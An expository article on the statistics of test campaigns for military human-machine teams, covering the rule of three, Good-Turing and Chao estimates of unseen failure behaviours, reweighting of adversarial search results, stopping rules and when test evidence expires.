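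When a trial reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. These questions also apply to human-machine teams. If observers and instruments catch only half of all failures, 300 runs with no noticed failures put the rate of noticed failures below 1%, but the true rate only below 2%. Testers can estimate the share they catch by planting known failures in some runs. Trial length matters because a pilot who has flown with the system for only a week has had little time to become complacent.

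### What makes runs representative

The rule of three applies only if the test runs are a representative sample of real missions. Bad weather, jamming and quiet flights have to come up as often in testing as they will in service, and the tests have to use the same software and the same kinds of crew. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Testers cannot try them all, but they can draw runs at random from a realistic mix.

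Each run also has to add new information. Suppose only pilots with a certain habit cause the failure, and six pilots without the habit fly 50 runs each. The testers have 300 runs without a failure but only six observations of pilots' habits. Solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 shows that up to 39% of pilots in service could still have the habit. Richard and colleagues warn more generally that when errors in repeated runs are correlated, the usual calculations can understate the uncertainty.

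Free play breaks these conditions by design, because opponents repeat the tricks that work, and a pilot misled by a relay climb on Monday will be wary on Tuesday. Adaptive search also breaks them, because each scenario depends on earlier results.

Finding no failures in a search that was looking for trouble is stronger evidence if failures are at least as likely in the search's scenarios as in service. The 1% limit then still holds and is probably pessimistic. But a scenario can be hard in one respect and easy in another. For example, a search that keeps the pilot busy with jamming and lost links won't show what a bored pilot does on a quiet flight.

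### Estimating what nobody has seen

To use the rule of three, testers have to know which failure they are counting. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology for estimating how much behaviour testers have yet to discover. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest will not catch every species, but the number of species caught only once is a good indication of how many were missed. Böhme treats each test run as an insect and each distinct behaviour as a species.

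In an invented campaign, testers fly 400 representative runs and see 14 kinds of unexpected behaviour. Six kinds appear once, three appear twice and the other five appear more often. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

f₁ / n = 6 / 400 = 1.5%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which dates from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. It works because any of the 400 runs could have come last, and the last run would have shown something new only if it contained a kind that appears in no other run. That is true of six of the 400 runs (if no run contained two of these kinds), and the next run should be much like the others. At this rate, the testers can expect to fly about 67 more runs before they see a new kind.

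A formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds remain unseen:

f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 36 / 6 = 6.

The testers have therefore found 14 of at least 20 kinds. The estimate is a minimum because many more kinds may be too rare to leave any trace in 400 runs.

Böhme also gives a formula for what further testing is likely to find. If u is the estimated number of unseen kinds, m more runs should reveal about

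u × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × u + f₁))ᵐ]

of them. With u = 6 and m = 400, the answer is 3.8. Doubling the campaign should therefore reveal about four more kinds and reduce the chance of a new kind on the next run to about 0.6%. Ecologists' usual advice is not to extrapolate beyond double the sample.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) derives the same ratio, f₁/n, for decisions about releasing software, where a user makes the next run. It finds that the estimate tends to overstate the danger, which is the safer error. A conventional statistical fit that includes only the behaviours already seen would put the chance of a new one at zero.

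### How far to trust the estimate

Böhme's estimates cover only behaviour that the test could have produced. If the simulated pilot follows a fixed rule, the six unseen kinds do not include the mistake at the ridge, however many runs the testers fly.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate kind. Two near misses could count as one kind if they are grouped by how close the aircraft came, or as two if they are grouped by cause, with one following a late position report and the other a careless turn. The table shows how much one such decision can change the estimates.

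| How the testers sort the behaviour | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Unseen kinds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sorting | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 6 |
| Split one kind seen twice into two kinds | 8 | 2 | 2.0% | 16 |
| Merge two kinds seen once into one kind | 4 | 4 | 1.0% | 2 |

The estimated chance of finding a new kind of behaviour changes moderately, but the estimated number of unseen kinds ranges from 2 to 16, so with samples this small that number is only a rough guide. Sorting by cause makes the most sense, since behaviours with the same cause usually need the same repair. The testers should write down their sorting rules before the campaign, have two people sort the behaviours independently, and report both sets of estimates.

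A single run can also show several new kinds at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which one test enters a long, rarely used part of a program, raising the number of code elements seen only once to 1,021 after 100 tests. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to about a fifth. In the invented campaign, if two of the six rare kinds had appeared in the same run, the corrected estimate would be 5/400, or 1.25%.

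The most serious problem arises when the search learns from its results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk in such searches. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level. The estimates had seemed to hold up reasonably well in Böhme's original experiments, which also used a search of this kind. It was run by AFL, a program that tests software by feeding it altered inputs and building on those that reach new code.

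This happens because the chance of finding a particular error rises as earlier results guide the search, while the ordinary estimate also includes the early runs, when that chance was lower. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but none is reliable yet. When Lee and Böhme compared several on adaptive searches, one underestimated the chance of a discovery by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and two others typically overestimated it by a factor of 30 to 70. For now, testers would do better to set aside part of the budget for randomly drawn runs and calculate the estimates from those alone.

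### From search results to a rate in service

When a search finds failures, analysts have to correct its failure rate for how often it tested each condition, as with the near miss. If a condition occurs in 2% of missions and the team fails in 10% of those, the condition adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, to the failure rate in service, however often the search tested it.

To estimate the overall rate, they repeat this multiplication for every condition and add the results, a method called reweighting. The table applies it to an invented search of 1,000 runs.

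| Condition | Share of missions | Runs in the search | Failures | Failure rate | Added to the rate in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link behind a ridge | 2% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0.20% |
| Heavy jamming | 3% | 350 | 7 | 2% | 0.06% |
| Everything else | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The team failed in 67 of the 1,000 runs, or 6.7%, but the reweighted rate is 0.26%. The true rate could be much higher, because the testers concentrated on difficult flights and did only 50 runs under the ordinary conditions in the last row, which make up 95% of missions. None of those 50 runs failed, but by the rule of three the failure rate under these conditions could still be as high as 6%, which would add 5.7 percentage points to the overall rate. The testers would need about 1,425 clean runs under ordinary conditions to bring that possible contribution down to 0.2 percentage points.

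Reweighting is also unreliable for conditions that the search tried only a few times. Suppose the search made two runs under another condition, which occurs in 1% of missions, and the team failed once. That failure would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, nearly twice as much as all the other failures together. If both runs had succeeded, the condition would have added nothing. Analysts cannot reweight a condition that the search never tried, because they have no failure rate to multiply.

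The 10% in the first row also needs checking. If the search favoured the worst ridges and the longest link failures, the team would fail less often behind a typical ridge. Analysts need either a random sample of runs within each condition or smaller categories, each with its own share of missions.

In war, an enemy may change how often each condition occurs. If it learns that the team fails in 10% of flights where the link is lost behind a ridge, it will try to cause that situation on every mission. The report on a test campaign should therefore give the failure rate for each condition as well as the overall rate.

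### When to stop

Each of the usual reasons for ending a campaign has some merit, and a programme under pressure can exploit every one of them.

| Stop when | Why it is useful | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The money runs out | Costs stay predictable | Set a small budget, or spend it on easy runs |
| The deadline arrives | Users get the system on time | Start late, or let repairs use up the test days |
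| New kinds of behaviour become rare | More testing would probably find little | Repeat familiar scenarios, or sort new behaviour into old kinds |
| The runs have covered the planned conditions | Obvious gaps become visible | Define broad conditions, or leave awkward ones off the list |
| The latest findings are minor | Testing continues while serious problems keep appearing | Downgrade a serious finding, or postpone the riskiest sessions |

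Most campaigns will probably end because money or time runs out, and neither is connected with the remaining risk. A falling discovery rate is more informative, but people often judge it by the time since the last discovery. In the invented campaign, where each run has a 1.5% chance of revealing a new kind of unexpected behaviour, the chance that the next 50 runs reveal nothing new is 47% (0.985⁵⁰).

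The time since the last discovery can mislead testers about when to stop, as Böhme's AFL campaign on an image-processing library shows. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path through the code, yet by Böhme's estimate it had found only about 78% of the paths within its reach, and the expected wait for another was a minute and a half. Twelve hours later, its last discovery was only 31 seconds old, although it had found about 98% of the paths and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

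Coverage has a similar weakness if a single run is enough to count a condition as covered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for machine-learning systems, which sets a minimum number of examples for each condition and estimates how much of the system's use will occur in conditions with fewer. The severity of the latest finding is the weakest guide to when to stop, since one harmless finding is little evidence of how serious the next will be. A serious finding near the end is still a good reason to continue, at least until the testers can explain it.

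Programmes can also restart the count after the team fails. Engineers change something, declare the fault repaired and begin a new series. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. Starting again after a real repair is right, because the earlier runs tested a different system, but the report should list every series, including those that ended in a failure.

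A sensible stopping rule combines several of these measures. For the invented flight, the testers might continue until the estimated chance that a randomly drawn run will reveal a new kind of unexpected behaviour falls below 1%, every important link has had at least 30 runs, and no serious finding remains unexplained. They should write the rule down before the first session and have somebody outside the programme approve any change to it. If the money runs out first, they should state this in the report, and officials can restrict the system to the conditions they tested.

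### When evidence expires

The results of even a well-run campaign describe only one team at one time. Defence rules require some retesting after changes, but testers still have to work out which results a change affects.

Software updates are the most frequent reason that test evidence expires. If each monthly update invalidates the earlier evidence and testers can fly only 50 representative runs a month, they can never show a failure rate below about 6%. To keep using older results, they need good reason to believe that the update could not have affected those results, for example because it changed only one isolated module and regression tests support this.

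Some systems change without an update. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes test results for systems that learn in service as only a "snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could include ground it can cross safely. Such a system may also forget its training for rare but important situations, because they seldom come up in everyday service. Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary command system that passes both its observations and its own inferences from one watch to the next. The incoming officer cannot tell which are which, and because the software version stays the same, nothing prompts a new test.

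New partners add links that nobody has tested. Results for the pilot and the two uncrewed aircraft may still hold if a tanker joins the mission, but not if the tanker's radio competes with theirs.

New crews bring different habits, and existing crews develop new ones. A test result from pilots in their first month with the aircraft should expire once most of the squadron has flown with it for a year.

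New tactics often change how common a condition is without changing how the team performs in it. If commanders send the team into mountains, for example, a lost link behind a ridge might occur in 20% of missions instead of 2%. If the team fails in 10% of the missions where the link is lost, testers can keep that rate and recalculate its contribution to the overall failure rate, which rises from 0.2% to 2%. A tactic that creates a new condition requires new runs. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and has to move from a minor conflict to a major one where the enemy jams GPS.

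Each result therefore needs a list of events that would invalidate it, and a named person who watches for them. The Department of Defense also expects testing to continue after fielding, because many of the worst failures are very rare. Records from real missions have the right mix of conditions by definition. If 3,000 of them showed no failures, they would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, provided the system stayed the same and someone would have noticed a failure.

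### A checklist for reading a campaign report

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which software, crews, partners and settings did the team test? | The report says only "the current system" |
| Which runs were a random sample of service, and which did testers or software choose? | One total combines them |
| How many different pilots took part, and for how long? | The report counts only runs |
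| How would the testers have noticed a failure? | Nobody planted a known failure to check |
| Which runs did they discard, and why? | "Simulator errors" that nobody investigated |
| Who sorted the behaviour into kinds, and by what rule? | The sorting changed late in the campaign |
| Which conditions had few runs or none? | The report gives an average without a breakdown |
| Why did the campaign end, and who chose the rule? | The rule appeared after the results |
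| Which findings remain unexplained? | The report lists only repaired faults |
| What would cancel the result, and who is watching for it? | The result has no expiry conditions |

"No collisions in 400 runs" would fail most of these checks. A more useful statement, with invented details, might read: "Twenty squadron pilots flew 400 simulated missions, drawn at random from the expected mix of missions, with software version 4.2. No aircraft collided, which puts the collision rate below about 0.8% if we can treat the missions as independent. We saw 14 other kinds of unexpected behaviour, two of them unexplained, and estimate a 1.5% chance that the next mission would show a new one. We flew no missions near a missile battery. This result no longer applies if the relay or routing software changes."
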